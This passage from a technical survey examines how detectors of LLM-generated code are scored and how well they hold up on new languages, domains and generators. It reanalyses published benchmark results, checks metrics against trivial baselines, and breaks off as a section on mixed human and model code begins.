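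The result for comments, a drop from 47.1% to 21.4%, has two possible explanations. Models may write comments in a recognisable way, which would help with real code too. But licence headers are also comments, and the specifications had removed them from the machine-written side only, so part of the drop could come from losing that accidental cue. Removing only the licence headers from the human files, then retraining and retesting, would show how much.

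Comment density seems to carry over to other languages and kinds of code. Yotkova and colleagues built a two-level decision tree based on the share of lines that are comments and the share of comment words that are verbs. It reached a macro F1 of 65.6 out of 100 on the contest's test data, which includes languages and domains absent from training. Classifiers built on three code encoders had scored 95 to 98 on data like the training set but only 25 to 49 on an early sample of the test data. The simple features may have kept working because they depend less on Python's layout, though the training and test data came from the same organisers.

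### A habit of models or a trace of collection

Layout probably reflects, at least partly, a real difference between model-written and human-written code. Models produce very regular indentation and spacing, while people are often inconsistent. The whitespace probe did about as well on models outside its training data as on the original four, so the difference isn't limited to one generator.

The way the code was collected could produce the same features. If a program cuts a method out of a class, the body may keep its eight spaces of indentation, while a model asked for the function alone would use four. A file from a Windows user may have different line endings from an answer returned through a model provider's interface. Average indentation also varies with the language and the depth of nesting, so if the human and generated code contain different mixes of languages, indentation could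 look like a sign of authorship.

The large difference between the results on the two datasets is hard to explain by the type of classifier alone. Random forests can find patterns that the whitespace probe, a linear classifier, would miss, but Nirob and colleagues' linear classifier still had an AUROC of 0.953 on their full set of features. The remaining difference must come from their extra features, from DroidCollection itself, or from both. Running the nine-feature probe on DroidCollection would be an easy way to narrow this down.

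AICD Bench's results hint that layout is a poor guide to whether unfamiliar code is LLM-generated. On the task with new languages and domains, the three best detectors that Orel and colleagues trained were DeBERTa and two simple classifiers based on words and short phrases. The simple classifiers use whitespace only to split the code, and DeBERTa's tokenizer discards line breaks. This evidence is weak, because the detectors differ in many other ways and all three did worse than guessing.

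Erasing layout from the test files can't decide between the two explanations, since a detector would lose accuracy whether it had relied on a habit or on a trace. These controls can:

| Control | If the cue is a habit of models | If the cue is a trace of collection |
|---|---|---|
| Process both classes in exactly the same way | The difference remains | The difference shrinks or disappears |
| Compare collections built by different methods | It points the same way in each | It weakens or reverses |
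| Remove it before training, then test on another collection | The score falls | The score stays the same or rises |

For the first control, standardising line endings and extracting every function with the same program would remove accidental traces of how the data was collected and leave most coding habits intact. Running the formatter Black on every Python file would remove both traces and habits, so a drop in the score wouldn't show which of them the detector had relied on. That test would still be useful to a company that already formats all its code, because its reviewers can't use even genuine layout habits once Black has erased them.

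## Scoring a detector: metrics, thresholds and trivial baselines

The same detector can look good or bad depending on the threshold for flagging code and the metric used to score its predictions. A published score is easier to judge when compared with that of a trivial detector that flags nothing, flags everything or tosses a coin. Several published detectors score below these baselines, and a few seem to have behaved like one of these trivial detectors.

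### The formulas

Machine-written code is the positive class. TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and q is the share of samples that are machine-written.

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)
- F1 of the machine class = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- F1 of the human class = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)
- Macro F1 = the plain average of the two F1 scores
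- Weighted F1 = q × F1 of the machine class + (1 − q) × F1 of the human class

With more than two classes, each class has its own F1 score, and the averages work the same way. "F1" alone usually means the F1 of the positive class.

The table below compares three trivial detectors with the example detector from the first section, which flagged 15 of 20 machine-written files and 4 of 80 human-written ones. The coin-toss row gives expected averages.

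| Detector | Accuracy | F1, machine class | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Flags nothing | 0.80 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Flags everything | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A detector that never flags anything gets fairly high accuracy because most of the files are human-written. Its macro F1 is 0.44, slightly below that of a coin toss, which gets some files in each class right. Orel and colleagues chose macro F1 for AICD Bench because the benchmark's classes differ in size and they wanted the small ones to count as much as the large ones.

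Macro F1 can fall sharply because of a few stray predictions when a class is missing from the test data. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a contest entry that classified code as human, machine, hybrid or adversarial. The test samples in Rust and PHP covered only two of these four classes, and the entry's macro and weighted F1 scores for those languages were far apart. Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.9 on both classes that are present. If it never predicts the other two, its macro F1 is 0.9. But if it predicts each missing class even once, two zeros enter the average, at least with the default settings of the Python library scikit-learn, and macro F1 drops to about 0.45. Weighted F1 hardly changes, because a class with no samples has no weight.

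### An accuracy of 88.4% and a macro F1 of 0.086

Subtask B of the SemEval contest has 11 classes: human and ten model families. Of the 500,000 training samples, 442,000 (88.4%) are human-written, and the two smallest families have about 2,000 samples each. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned CodeBERT on this data without correcting for the imbalance. The model had an accuracy of 88.4% but a macro F1 of 0.086.

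A program that always answers "human" would also have an accuracy of 88.4%. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.884 / 1.884, or 0.938, on the human class and 0 on the other ten, so its macro F1 would be 0.938 / 11, or 0.085. Chauhan and Nur recognise that their system was answering "human" almost every time, but they give this trivial baseline a macro F1 of 0.091 and conclude that the system did worse. That figure appears to be 1/11, which would require a perfect F1 on the human class. A program that labels machine-written code as human can't achieve that, so the system probably matched the baseline. They also report a weighted F1 of 0.876, but it can't be higher than about 0.84 with these class sizes and a macro F1 of 0.086.

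Their second version gave errors on rare classes more weight during training. On the validation data, macro F1 rose to 0.345, four times the first version's score, and accuracy fell to 78.7%. The lost accuracy must come from human-written code. Chauhan and Nur attribute it to machine-written samples that the system now classifies correctly, but correct answers raise accuracy. Of every 100 samples, 88.4 are human-written, and the system got at most 78.7 of those right, so it attributed at least 11% of the human-written samples to a model. A teacher who used it to look for cheating would falsely accuse at least that share of honest students.

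### What "below random" means in AICD Bench

All the detectors that Orel and colleagues trained for Task 1 of AICD Bench, the two-label task, did worse than random guessing. Guessing had a macro F1 of 45.73 out of 100, and always choosing the larger class scored 43.83. Six of the trained detectors had the same score, 18.02. Orel and colleagues don't explain the coincidence, but the six may have labeled every sample as the smaller class, which would score about 18.0 given the class sizes implied by the 43.83.

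1. Suppose a detector always predicts a class that makes up a share p of the samples. Its precision on that class is p and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).
2. Its F1 on the other class is 0, so its macro F1 is half of that, p / (1 + p).
3. For the majority baseline, p / (1 + p) = 0.4383, which gives p = 0.78. The smaller class is therefore about 22% of the test data.
4. Always predicting the smaller class gives 0.22 / 1.22, or about 0.18.

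If the two classes make up 78.02% and 21.98% of the test set, a detector that gives every sample the same label scores either 43.83 or 18.02, depending on the label. These match the two published scores to the last digit, so each of the six detectors almost certainly gave every test sample the same label.

The label must have been "machine-written", because that is the smaller class. Xu and colleagues scored 20,000 files from this task, and 15,519 of them (77.6%) were human-written. So the six detectors that used measurements of the syntax tree, with or without word counts, had a false-positive rate of 100%. Orel and colleagues say the test code was structured very differently from the training code, which may be why these detectors failed.

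The other detectors' scores are harder to interpret, because macro F1 doesn't show which errors a detector made. DeBERTa, the best of the neural networks, scored 34.13. A program that ignored the code and flagged 78% of files at random would score about 34.3. So DeBERTa may have had little or no ability to tell the classes apart, or it may have had some ability but flagged far too many files.

A detector can also score below random even if it ranks files better than chance. Fast-DetectGPT, the likelihood method that needs no training, scored 44.99 in the tests by Orel and colleagues, just below random guessing. On the 20,000 files used by Xu and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.637, which is better than chance, and its macro F1 was 53.2 at a threshold that only 1% of the human-written files exceeded. The two teams may have set the method up differently, but the threshold probably explains much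 of the difference.

The same check works on other tasks, such as Task 2, which asks for the model family. Always choosing the largest class scores 5.43, and the CodeT5+ encoder got the same score. Orel and colleagues confirm that the encoder was strongly biased towards a single class.

### Two kinds of F1 in one table

Patterson and colleagues tested two detectors, DroidDetect and AIGCode Detector, on HybridCodeAuthorship. AIGCode Detector is a likelihood method that uses CodeBERT to replace parts of the code and then measures how much the probabilities change. The results table has 12 rows of precision, recall and F1 for each detector, one for each combination of generator, unit (lines or chunks) and kind of line. AIGCode Detector has the higher F1 in all 12, and Patterson and colleagues conclude that it easily outperformed DroidDetect.

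The two columns may not be comparable. For any single class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it must lie between them. DroidDetect's F1 scores do. In one row, a precision of 0.197 and a recall of 0.986 give the reported F1 of 0.328. AIGCode Detector's F1 scores fall outside that range in 11 of the 12 rows. One row has a precision of 0.54, a recall of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.48, although the harmonic mean of the first two is 0.55.

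Macro averages can produce a row like that, because the average of two F1 scores can be lower than both the average precision and the average recall. So DroidDetect's column seems to cover only the AI-written class, while AIGCode Detector's seems to average the AI and human classes. This is an inference from the arithmetic, because Patterson and colleagues don't say which kind of F1 they used.

The rows for Llama 4 Scout support reading the reported precision as a macro average. DroidDetect's precision of 0.017 and recall of 0.983 on one set of lines imply that Llama 4 Scout wrote at most 1.7% of them. AIGCode Detector's reported precision on the same lines is 0.50, which is what guessing would give if the figure is a macro average. If it is instead the precision for the AI class, half of the detector's flags were right even though fewer than one line in 50 was AI-written.

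The averaging could even change which detector is better. AIGCode Detector's best F1, 0.56, comes with a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.57. DroidDetect's results on the same lines imply that a model wrote at most 20% of them. Suppose there are 1,000 lines, 190 of them AI-written, and that a detector flags 68 of those and 178 of the human-written ones:

| | AI class | Human class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
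| Precision | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| F1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The averages match the published row, but the F1 on the AI class is only 0.31, slightly lower than both DroidDetect's 0.328 and the 0.32 that a program would get by flagging every line. DroidDetect probably flagged nearly every line, since it had low precision and found 98% to 99% of the AI-written lines in all six line-level rows.

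The F1 of 0.56 applies only to code from one generator, GPT-OSS-120b, and only to lines that Patterson and colleagues class as trivial, such as blank lines, simple comments and single brackets. The best F1 on other lines is 0.53.

Xu and colleagues compare their detector, which scores code line by line, with this number. They report an F1 of 62.5 out of 100 on HybridCodeAuthorship and present it as an improvement on 56. They state that their score is plain F1, not macro F1, so if the 56 is a macro average, they are comparing two different measures.

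The units scored also differ. Xu and colleagues scored what they call attribution runs. If a run is an unbroken stretch of lines by one author, human and AI runs must alternate within a file, so about half of all runs are AI-written. Flagging every run as AI-written would then give an F1 of about 0.65, higher than their detector's. The detector's AUROC of 0.589 on the same runs also suggests that it was only a little better than guessing.

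Their comparison with other detectors in the same table has a similar problem. CodeBERT ranked the runs better, with an AUROC of 0.666, but its F1 was only 11.4. That F1 is what one would expect if the threshold were set so that 1% of human runs exceed it, because such a threshold misses nearly all the AI-written runs. Xu and colleagues chose their own detector's threshold to give the best F1 on their development data. A fair comparison would use the same kind of threshold for every detector. To compare a new detector with the 0.56, a team would need to rerun AIGCode Detector and compute both scores in the same way.

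### AUROC and the strict end of the curve

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the average true-positive rate as the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 100%, so it includes many thresholds that nobody would use. The part of the curve where the false-positive rate is below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to AUROC. A detector could therefore go from catching nearly every machine-written file in that range to catching almost none, and lose no more than 0.01 there.

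Xu and colleagues show how far the two measures can diverge. In one experiment, they retrained their likelihood-ratio detector on a tenth of the data. In another, they kept all the data but changed how the detector scored a file. It looked for the point where the author seemed to change and averaged only the token scores after it, rather than those for the whole file.

| Version | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
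|---|---|---|
| Full training data, average over the file | 0.838 | 47.1% |
| A tenth of the training data | 0.783 | 27.9% |
| Average after the change point | 0.820 | 22.4% |

With a tenth of the data, the detector loses only 0.055 of AUROC but catches two fifths fewer machine-written files at the strict threshold. Of the two weaker versions, the change-point version has the higher AUROC but the lower TPR at a 1% false-positive rate. Someone sorting training data, who can tolerate some wrong flags, might reasonably prefer the change-point version, but a teacher would be better off with the other one.

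Among detectors trained on other data and tested on DroidCollection, the best one depended on the measure. An ordinary classifier had the highest AUROC, the line-scoring detector caught the most machine-written files at a 1% false-positive rate, and the likelihood ratio had the highest macro F1. A team could therefore truthfully present any of the three as the best by reporting only one measure.

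TPR at 1% FPR is noisier than AUROC because a few human-written files determine the threshold. The test set has 2,541 human-written files, so about 25 of them score above the threshold. Xu and colleagues estimate that using a tenth of the data lowers TPR by between 15.2 and 21.7 percentage points. In a benchmark with 200 human-written files, only two would score above the threshold, so one unusual program could change the result considerably.

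### Detectors that flag nothing, or everything

At a strict threshold, a detector that can't tell the classes apart flags almost nothing, so its macro F1 is close to that of a program that labels every file human-written. This baseline depends on the class sizes. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, it was 33.3 out of 100 for files that a model wrote from a specification, where each class had 2,541 files. It was 39.8 for files in which a model had filled gaps, because only 1,300 of those were compared with the same 2,541 human-written files.

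| Kind of file | Flags nothing, macro F1 | UniXcoder, macro F1 | UniXcoder, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from a specification | 33.3 | 74.7 | 53.1% |
| Model completed a human beginning | 38.6 | 41.8 | 3.3% |
| Model filled gaps | 39.8 | 41.7 | 2.0% |

UniXcoder scored 41.7 but caught only one in 50 gap-filled files. Most of its score came from correctly labelling human-written files as human.

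Plain F1 has the opposite weakness when most of the test data is positive. The whole test set has 11,773 AI-involved files and 2,541 human-written ones, so flagging every file gives an F1 of 0.903 and an accuracy of 82.2%. The likelihood ratio had an F1 of only 0.795 and an accuracy of 71.7% at the threshold that maximized its accuracy on the development data. Xu and colleagues therefore left plain F1 and accuracy out of their main comparison. The best measure for a user also depends on what proportion of the code they check is machine-written, which is rarely close to the proportion in a benchmark.

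### Choosing a threshold and moving it to new data

Reasonable rules for choosing a threshold can give very different answers. Yotkova and colleagues flagged contest samples in which the share of lines that looked like ordinary text exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.8% maximised Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. They chose 30% instead because they cared more about avoiding false flags. At 30%, the rule flagged only 0.1% of human-written training samples, but it caught only 10.3% of the machine-written ones.

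A threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another. Yotkova and colleagues grouped samples by length into short, medium and long, and tuned a separate threshold for each group on the validation data. This improved the validation score considerably, but the thresholds did not transfer reliably to the test data.

Xu and colleagues tested their detector on data in which 32.8% of files mixed human and machine-written code, compared with 8.9% in their development data. Mixed files tend to score between purely human and purely machine-written ones. They chose their looser threshold for its accuracy on the development data, so it suited files with a single author. On the test data, it caught 89.3% of full rewrites but only 26.3% of files that a model had completed and 12.7% of those in which it had filled gaps.

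A threshold based on the false-positive rate should work better on new data because it depends only on human-written code. It doesn't change when models improve or the share of mixed files grows, although the number of files it catches may change. The study's stricter threshold, set for a 1% false-positive rate on the development data, wrongly flagged 0.67% of the human-written test files and a similar share of the files from before 2022.

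Those averages combine programming languages with different false-positive rates. Among the older files, the same threshold wrongly flagged 0.33% of Python files and 1.42% of PHP files. Setting a separate threshold for each language would reduce the difference, but would require enough human-written files in every language. That collection has only 133 Rust files, so a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would depend on a single file.

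Many published results choose the threshold on the test data, which avoids the problem of moving it from one dataset to another. Xu and colleagues used a form of AICD Bench with no development data, and set each detector's threshold so that exactly 1% of the human-written test files exceeded it. They acknowledge that this makes the macro F1 scores optimistic. The comparison between detectors is fair because each gets the same advantage, but a user with unlabelled code cannot find that threshold. The user must choose one using other data, and its false-positive rate on the new code could be well above or below 1%.

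## Accuracy on unseen languages, domains and generators

Most published scores come from test data that resemble the training data. In practice, detectors are also used on code from other programming languages, other domains and newer generators. Researchers call any such difference from the training data a distribution shift. Detectors usually lose some accuracy on a new language and can lose nearly all of it on a new domain.

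### A new domain

Orel and colleagues trained the smaller DroidDetect model on one of DroidCollection's three domains at a time and tested it on all of them. The scores are weighted F1 out of 100, with two labels:

| Trained on | General code | Contest code | Research code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General code | 99.3 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| Contest code | 49.6 | 98.3 | 60.8 |
| Research code | 47.0 | 48.0 | 72.6 |
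| All three | 99.2 | 98.2 | 87.6 |

Random guessing scores 50 when the two classes are the same size, so the detector trained on contest code probably did no better than chance on general code. The detector trained on general code did little better on contest code.

Unusually, the detector trained on general code did better on research code than the one trained on research code. There may have been too few research samples to learn from, since adding the other two domains to the training data raised the score to 87.6.

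The drops across domains in DroidCollection may reflect differences in prompts as well as in the kind of code. Many contest problems have a statement that the generators could work from. Much of the general code has none, so models wrote its counterparts from inverse instructions or docstrings.

### A new language

The team also trained one detector per language, again with two labels. Each row is a training language and each column a test language:

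| Trained on | C/C++ | C# | Go | Java | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 99.0 | 96.6 | 67.3 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 91.2 |
| C# | 93.7 | 99.2 | 78.9 | 95.2 | 71.1 | 89.9 |
| Go | 93.3 | 86.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 71.5 | 88.7 |
| Java | 95.5 | 96.4 | 94.6 | 99.3 | 75.6 | 80.3 |
| Python | 80.3 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 88.8 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| JavaScript | 95.8 | 97.4 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 97.8 |

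The 30 scores on unfamiliar languages average 86.1, compared with 55.9 for the six scores on unfamiliar domains.

Python is the hardest unseen language here. Detectors trained without Python scored between 69.0 and 75.6 on it, although the detector trained on Python did fairly well on other languages. Orel and colleagues attribute the pattern to syntax. C, C# and Java look alike, and detectors transfer easily between them, while Python and JavaScript are less like the other languages.

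The scores fit this explanation for Python but not for JavaScript, where detectors trained on other languages averaged 87.3. They averaged only 79.7 on Go. When the team added the machine-refined label, Go had the lowest average, at 55.9, just below Python's 57.0. Go's syntax resembles C's, but many Go projects run gofmt on every file, so a detector that associates regular layout with models could flag human-written Go. Formatting can't fully explain Go's low average, because the detector trained on Java scored 94.6 on Go. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since there is only one score for each pair of languages.

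### Language and domain together

Task 1 of AICD Bench changes both. The detectors learn from contest-style code in Python, Java and C++, and Orel and colleagues averaged their macro F1 scores over four kinds of test data:

| Test data | Average macro F1 | Standard deviation between detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain, familiar language | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Familiar domain, new language | 0.42 | 0.12 |
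| New domain, familiar language | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| New domain, new language | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Scores varied widely around the average of 0.63. The neural detectors recognised machine-written code almost perfectly when both domain and language were familiar, but the simpler classifiers did much worse. Scores were highest for Python, the most common language in the training data, and lowest for PHP.

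Orel and colleagues conclude that domain matters more than language. The stronger evidence for this is that the average score fell from 0.63 to 0.42 when only the language was new, and from 0.63 to 0.20 when only the domain was new. They also base the conclusion on the finding that a new language made no difference once the domain was new, but by then the scores had almost no room to fall. Six of the detectors seem to have labelled every test sample machine-written, which scores 0.18 on the whole test set, and an average of 0.20 suggests that the others did nearly the same on new domains.

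Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no training on the benchmark, did better than any trained detector. Orel and colleagues gave it a list of typical signs of human and machine authorship and told it to reason before answering. With this prompt, it scored a macro F1 of 62.3 out of 100 on a 5% sample of the data, compared with 57.2 when the prompt asked only for a label. They write that the longer prompt helped consistently, but it lowered Gemma 3 27B's score from 58.5 to 54.9.

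There is a similar gap in Task 3, which has four classes. Detectors averaged a macro F1 of 0.366 on test data from the same sources as the training data and 0.119 on data from The Heap and Swallow Code. Part of that drop may come from how macro F1 is calculated, because the score can fall sharply when classes are missing from the test data, and the new sources seem to supply only human-written and hybrid samples.

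### Why a new domain does more damage

Contest solutions written by people are usually short, with few comments, so a detector trained on them could learn to treat explanatory comments as a sign of generated code. That rule would still work on contest code in an unfamiliar language, because contestants leave out comments in C# as well as in Python. But research code written by people often has long explanations, as Orel and colleagues point out, and the rule would wrongly flag such code as generated.

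Names also carry over between languages, because the words that the simple classifiers associated with models, such as "answer" and "result", can appear in any language. Orel and colleagues use this to explain why a support vector machine based on words and short phrases beat every neural network on Task 1, with a score of 43.05. But always answering "human" scores 43.83, so the classifier may have given that answer most of the time.

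If this account is right, most errors on new domains should be false positives, since people adapt their style to the job and the training data covered only one job. The samples that all the detectors got wrong fit this account. They were all human-written, and Orel and colleagues saw no consistent signs of LLM generation in them.

However, the six detectors that apparently flagged everything would be enough to produce that result. Better evidence for a surplus of false positives comes from the SemEval contest, where teams published precision and recall or tried more than one threshold.

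### The SemEval contest

The binary subtask of SemEval's 2026 contest has much the same design as AICD Bench's Task 1. Of its 500,000 training samples, Yotkova and colleagues count about 457,000 in Python, and the rest are in C++ and Java. The 500,000 test samples add Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript, as well as research and production code. The macro F1 of Chauhan and Nur's system fell from 0.993 on validation data to 0.845 on the test set.

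*Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. A fine-tuned CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.9935 on its training data and 0.3532 on unseen languages and domains. The second figure is exactly the harmonic mean of the reported precision (0.2210) and recall (0.8789), so it must be the F1 of the machine-written class alone and isn't comparable with 0.845.

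The detector's precision suggests that it barely distinguished machine-written code from human-written code. A detector that flags samples at random has a precision equal to the share of machine-written code, which is about 22% in AICD Bench's Task 1 test data. If the share is the same in the contest, the detector flagged about 87% of the human-written samples, almost the same as its rate on machine-written ones. Its macro F1 would then be about 0.29, close to the 0.305 of the organisers' own CodeBERT baseline. Labelling every sample human would score higher, at about 0.44.

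Raising the threshold can recover some of the lost score. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* compares models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the team's fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B scored 0.480. When the team flagged only samples that the model gave a 1.0 probability of being machine-written, the score rose to 0.698. The model had evidently given high probabilities to a lot of human-written code, but even higher ones to much of the machine-written code. Model size made little difference, and the 70-billion-parameter model reached only 0.564 with the stricter threshold.

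Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, came sixth of 81 teams with a score of 0.737. They also used CodeBERT, so the choice of encoder can't explain the difference from the baseline's 0.305. Their method prepares the detector for unfamiliar languages:

1. Train on two of the three languages, with equal numbers of samples per language and label, and test on the third. Repeat until each language has been the unfamiliar one.
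2. Find the threshold with the best macro F1 on those unfamiliar languages.
3. Find another threshold on 1,000 difficult samples that a simple classifier had got wrong.
4. Use the average of the two thresholds, with separate adjustments for languages that a program can recognise.

During training they also removed some comments and file headers at random and replaced some numbers and text strings with placeholders. This makes the detector less likely to rely on details that differ between languages, such as length. Machine-written samples were longer than human-written ones in the Python training data but shorter in the C++ and Java data.

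On a labelled part of the test data, the detector still made more errors on new languages, with an error rate of 20% for JavaScript and 19% for C, compared with 14% for C++ and Java. Ispas and Nisioi didn't test the parts of their method separately, so it isn't clear which parts helped. Step 1 simulates only a change of language, because they had only contest code to train on. The difficult samples may have helped more with the change of domain, because they led to a threshold that didn't depend on the easy cases.

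Chauhan and Nur trained UniXcoder to rely less on names. One of their techniques replaces names with placeholders and penalises the detector if its answer changes. The penalty, called a symmetric KL divergence, is in its usual form

D = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p and q are the class probabilities for the original and altered code. If the detector puts the chance of machine authorship at 0.9 for the original and 0.6 after the names change, D is 0.54. If the two answers agree, D is 0. They also dropped random tokens and trained on samples with mixed content. Their 0.845 is far above the 0.669 that Ispas and Nisioi got with the same encoder, though some other figures in their paper don't fit together, so the result needs some caution.

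Other teams benefited from training less. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026) scored 0.789 by having a language model answer with a single token that stood for the class. They balanced the languages, used a low learning rate and went through the data only once, so that the model wouldn't adapt too closely to contest code. Pre-training on code doesn't seem to be essential. In *WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026) found that the general-purpose ModernBERT outperformed more specialised models, and the mcdok team's best model was also general-purpose.

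| System | Main adjustment | Test macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' CodeBERT | none | 0.305 |
| *mcdok*, Gemma 3 27B | threshold of 0.5 | 0.480 |
| *mcdok*, Gemma 3 27B | threshold of 1.0 | 0.698 |
| Ispas and Nisioi, CodeBERT | practice on held-out languages, adjusted thresholds | 0.737 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues | balanced languages, one pass through the data | 0.789 |
| Chauhan and Nur, UniXcoder | less reliance on names | 0.845 |

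The organisers released a small sample of the test code, and the mcdok team used it to decide which version of each model to keep, as the rules allowed. A company with no labelled examples of its own code couldn't choose between versions this way.

### New generators

Detectors seem to lose less accuracy when the generator changes than when the domain changes, at least when the generators are of similar age. In CodeMirage, fine-tuned detectors such as CodeT5+ have F1 scores above 80% on unseen generators. Orel and colleagues suspect that this benchmark is already too easy.

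Xu and colleagues ran a more controlled test with current models. They started from the same human files and used the same procedure, but generated the code with the four models they had kept out of training. The table compares the results at a 1% false-positive rate. ImBD is the detector that trains a language model to prefer machine-written code.

| Detector | Macro F1, familiar models | Macro F1, new models | TPR, familiar models | TPR, new models |
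|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 63.6 | 61.7 | 35.5% | 32.9% |
| CodeBERT | 72.2 | 64.9 | 48.9% | 37.5% |
| UniXcoder | 74.7 | 68.5 | 53.1% | 43.0% |
| ImBD | 57.0 | 57.8 | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary classifier on the ratio's underlying model | 79.3 | 71.6 | 61.1% | 48.0% |
| DroidDetect | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 89.1 | 89.4 | 79.4% | 80.1% |

The likelihood ratio's score did not drop, which suggests that current models from different companies produce code with many of the same patterns when given the same kind of specification. Overlapping training data could be one reason. But five of the other six detectors lost between 1.9 and 7.7 points, so they had probably also learned patterns specific to the first four models.

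The new models' files may also be slightly easier to classify because they are longer, averaging 105 lines compared with 93 for the familiar models, which gives a detector more evidence. A version of the likelihood-ratio detector that scores blocks of eight lines improved from 86.3 to 90.7. The ordinary classifiers' scores might therefore have fallen further on files of equal length. Xu and colleagues also report one combined score for the four new models, which could hide a poor result on one of them.

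In Task 2 of AICD Bench, detectors have to name the family of the model that wrote the code. Their average macro F1 was 0.149 for generators in the training data and 0.046 for unseen members of the same families, while random guessing scores about 0.057 on the whole test set. Orel and colleagues take the gap as a sign of large differences within families, though the averages include several detectors that almost always gave the same answer. A detector can apparently recognise code from a new model as machine-written without being able to identify the model's family.

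The contest's version of this task had similar results. Ispas and Nisioi's best entry scored 0.422 and came seventh of 34, while *mcdok* scored 0.396 and the CodeBERT baseline 0.229. All four encoders that Ispas and Nisioi tried had an F1 of at least 0.80 on human-written code. None scored above 0.11 on one of the machine classes, apparently DeepSeek's, although some smaller classes were easier.

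Differences between older and newer models may affect detection more than differences between current ones. Log-rank, the likelihood statistic based on each token's rank, has an AUROC of 0.626 on DroidCollection and 0.665 on Task 1 of AICD Bench, whose generators date from 2025 or earlier. On whole files from the 2026 models, its AUROC is 0.415, which is slightly worse than chance. The prompts and the human-written code also differ between these collections, so the age of the models may not be the only cause. A test that gave old and new models the same prompts would separate the effect of model age from these other differences.

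### From one benchmark to another

Moving to another team's benchmark changes the language mix, domain, generators and prompts at once. Xu and colleagues tested transfer by applying detectors trained on their own files to AICD Bench and DroidCollection without further training. To test adaptation, they first trained the detectors on each benchmark's training data. These results are for the version of their detector that scores blocks of 16 lines and averages the scores over the file. Code counts as positive if a model was involved in any way.

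| Test data | AUROC, transfer | AUROC, adaptation | TPR at 1% FPR, transfer | TPR at 1% FPR, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICD Bench Task 1 | 0.773 | 0.806 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| AICD Bench Task 3 | 0.628 | 0.960 | 3.6% | 73.3% |
| DroidCollection | 0.603 | 0.996 | 3.3% | 93.5% |

The detector found one in 30 machine-written files on DroidCollection before adaptation and more than nine in ten afterward. It clearly had the capacity to separate the classes, but training on its first dataset hadn't enabled it to do so on DroidCollection. No other detector transferred much better. The highest transfer AUROC on DroidCollection was 0.725, from the ordinary classifier built on the same underlying model.

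Adaptation helped far less on Task 1, where the training data contain only contest code in three languages and the test data go well beyond that. Training on a benchmark's own data therefore works when those data resemble the test data, and much the same resemblance made the original scores so high.

Xu and colleagues conclude that most of the differences between human and machine code in these two benchmarks are specific to how each team generated its data. Orel and colleagues' results on DroidCollection support this. The CoDet-M4 detector had trained on answers from Codeforces and LeetCode, and DroidCollection took some of its contest code from CoDet-M4. Yet the detector scored only 44.6 out of 100 on DroidCollection's contest code, while the same kind of model scored 98.2 after training on DroidCollection. Both models had trained on contest code, so the generators and prompts are more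 likely than the domain to explain the difference.

That conclusion may be too strong. Xu and colleagues trained their detectors on 12,002 files by people and four models, plus some mixed files. The transfer tests changed nearly everything at once and included adversarial code, which the detectors had never seen. The drop shows that patterns learned from one narrow collection transfer badly, but a detector trained on a wider range of code might learn patterns that transfer better.

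### The case for broader training data

Orel and colleagues make that case with DroidCollection. When trained on all three domains, DroidDetect scored almost as well as the single-domain versions on general and contest code, and 15 points higher on research code. The larger model reached 93.2 on research code and between 98.7 and 99.5 on every language. Training on the same data also raised older detectors' averages over the three domains, from 41.1 to 91.6 for GPTSniffer and from 54.5 to 93.6 for the CoDet-M4 detector.

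These results show that one detector can learn several domains and languages without losing accuracy on one to gain it on another. This isn't obvious in advance, since a comment might be a sign of LLM authorship in contest code but of human authorship in research code. The broadly trained detector would be much better for a user whose code resembles something in DroidCollection.

A detector's scores after training on all three domains don't show that it would work on a fourth. The test samples come from the same sources, generators and prompts as the training samples, so none of the test domains is new to the detector. Training on two domains and testing on the third would check this more directly, but Orel and colleagues tested only detectors trained on one domain or on all three. AICD Bench's Task 1 also doesn't show whether training on several domains helps with a new one, because its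 training data cover a single domain.

HybridCodeAuthorship provides one test of DroidDetect, a broadly trained detector, on another team's data, and DroidDetect seems to have flagged nearly every line. But single lines are very different from the samples it was trained on. A fairer test would run the released version of DroidDetect on the whole files that Xu and colleagues collected, since their own DroidDetect results come from a version trained on their data.

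## Code written partly by a model or made to look human

Detectors score highest on code that a model wrote entirely. At a strict threshold, they miss most files that contain both human and model code. How many they miss depends heavily on how the researchers combined the two.

### Ways to mix two authors

Mixed files in the benchmarks start as human-written files, which a model then changes in one of four ways:

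| Method | What the model does | What remains of the human text |
|---|---|---|
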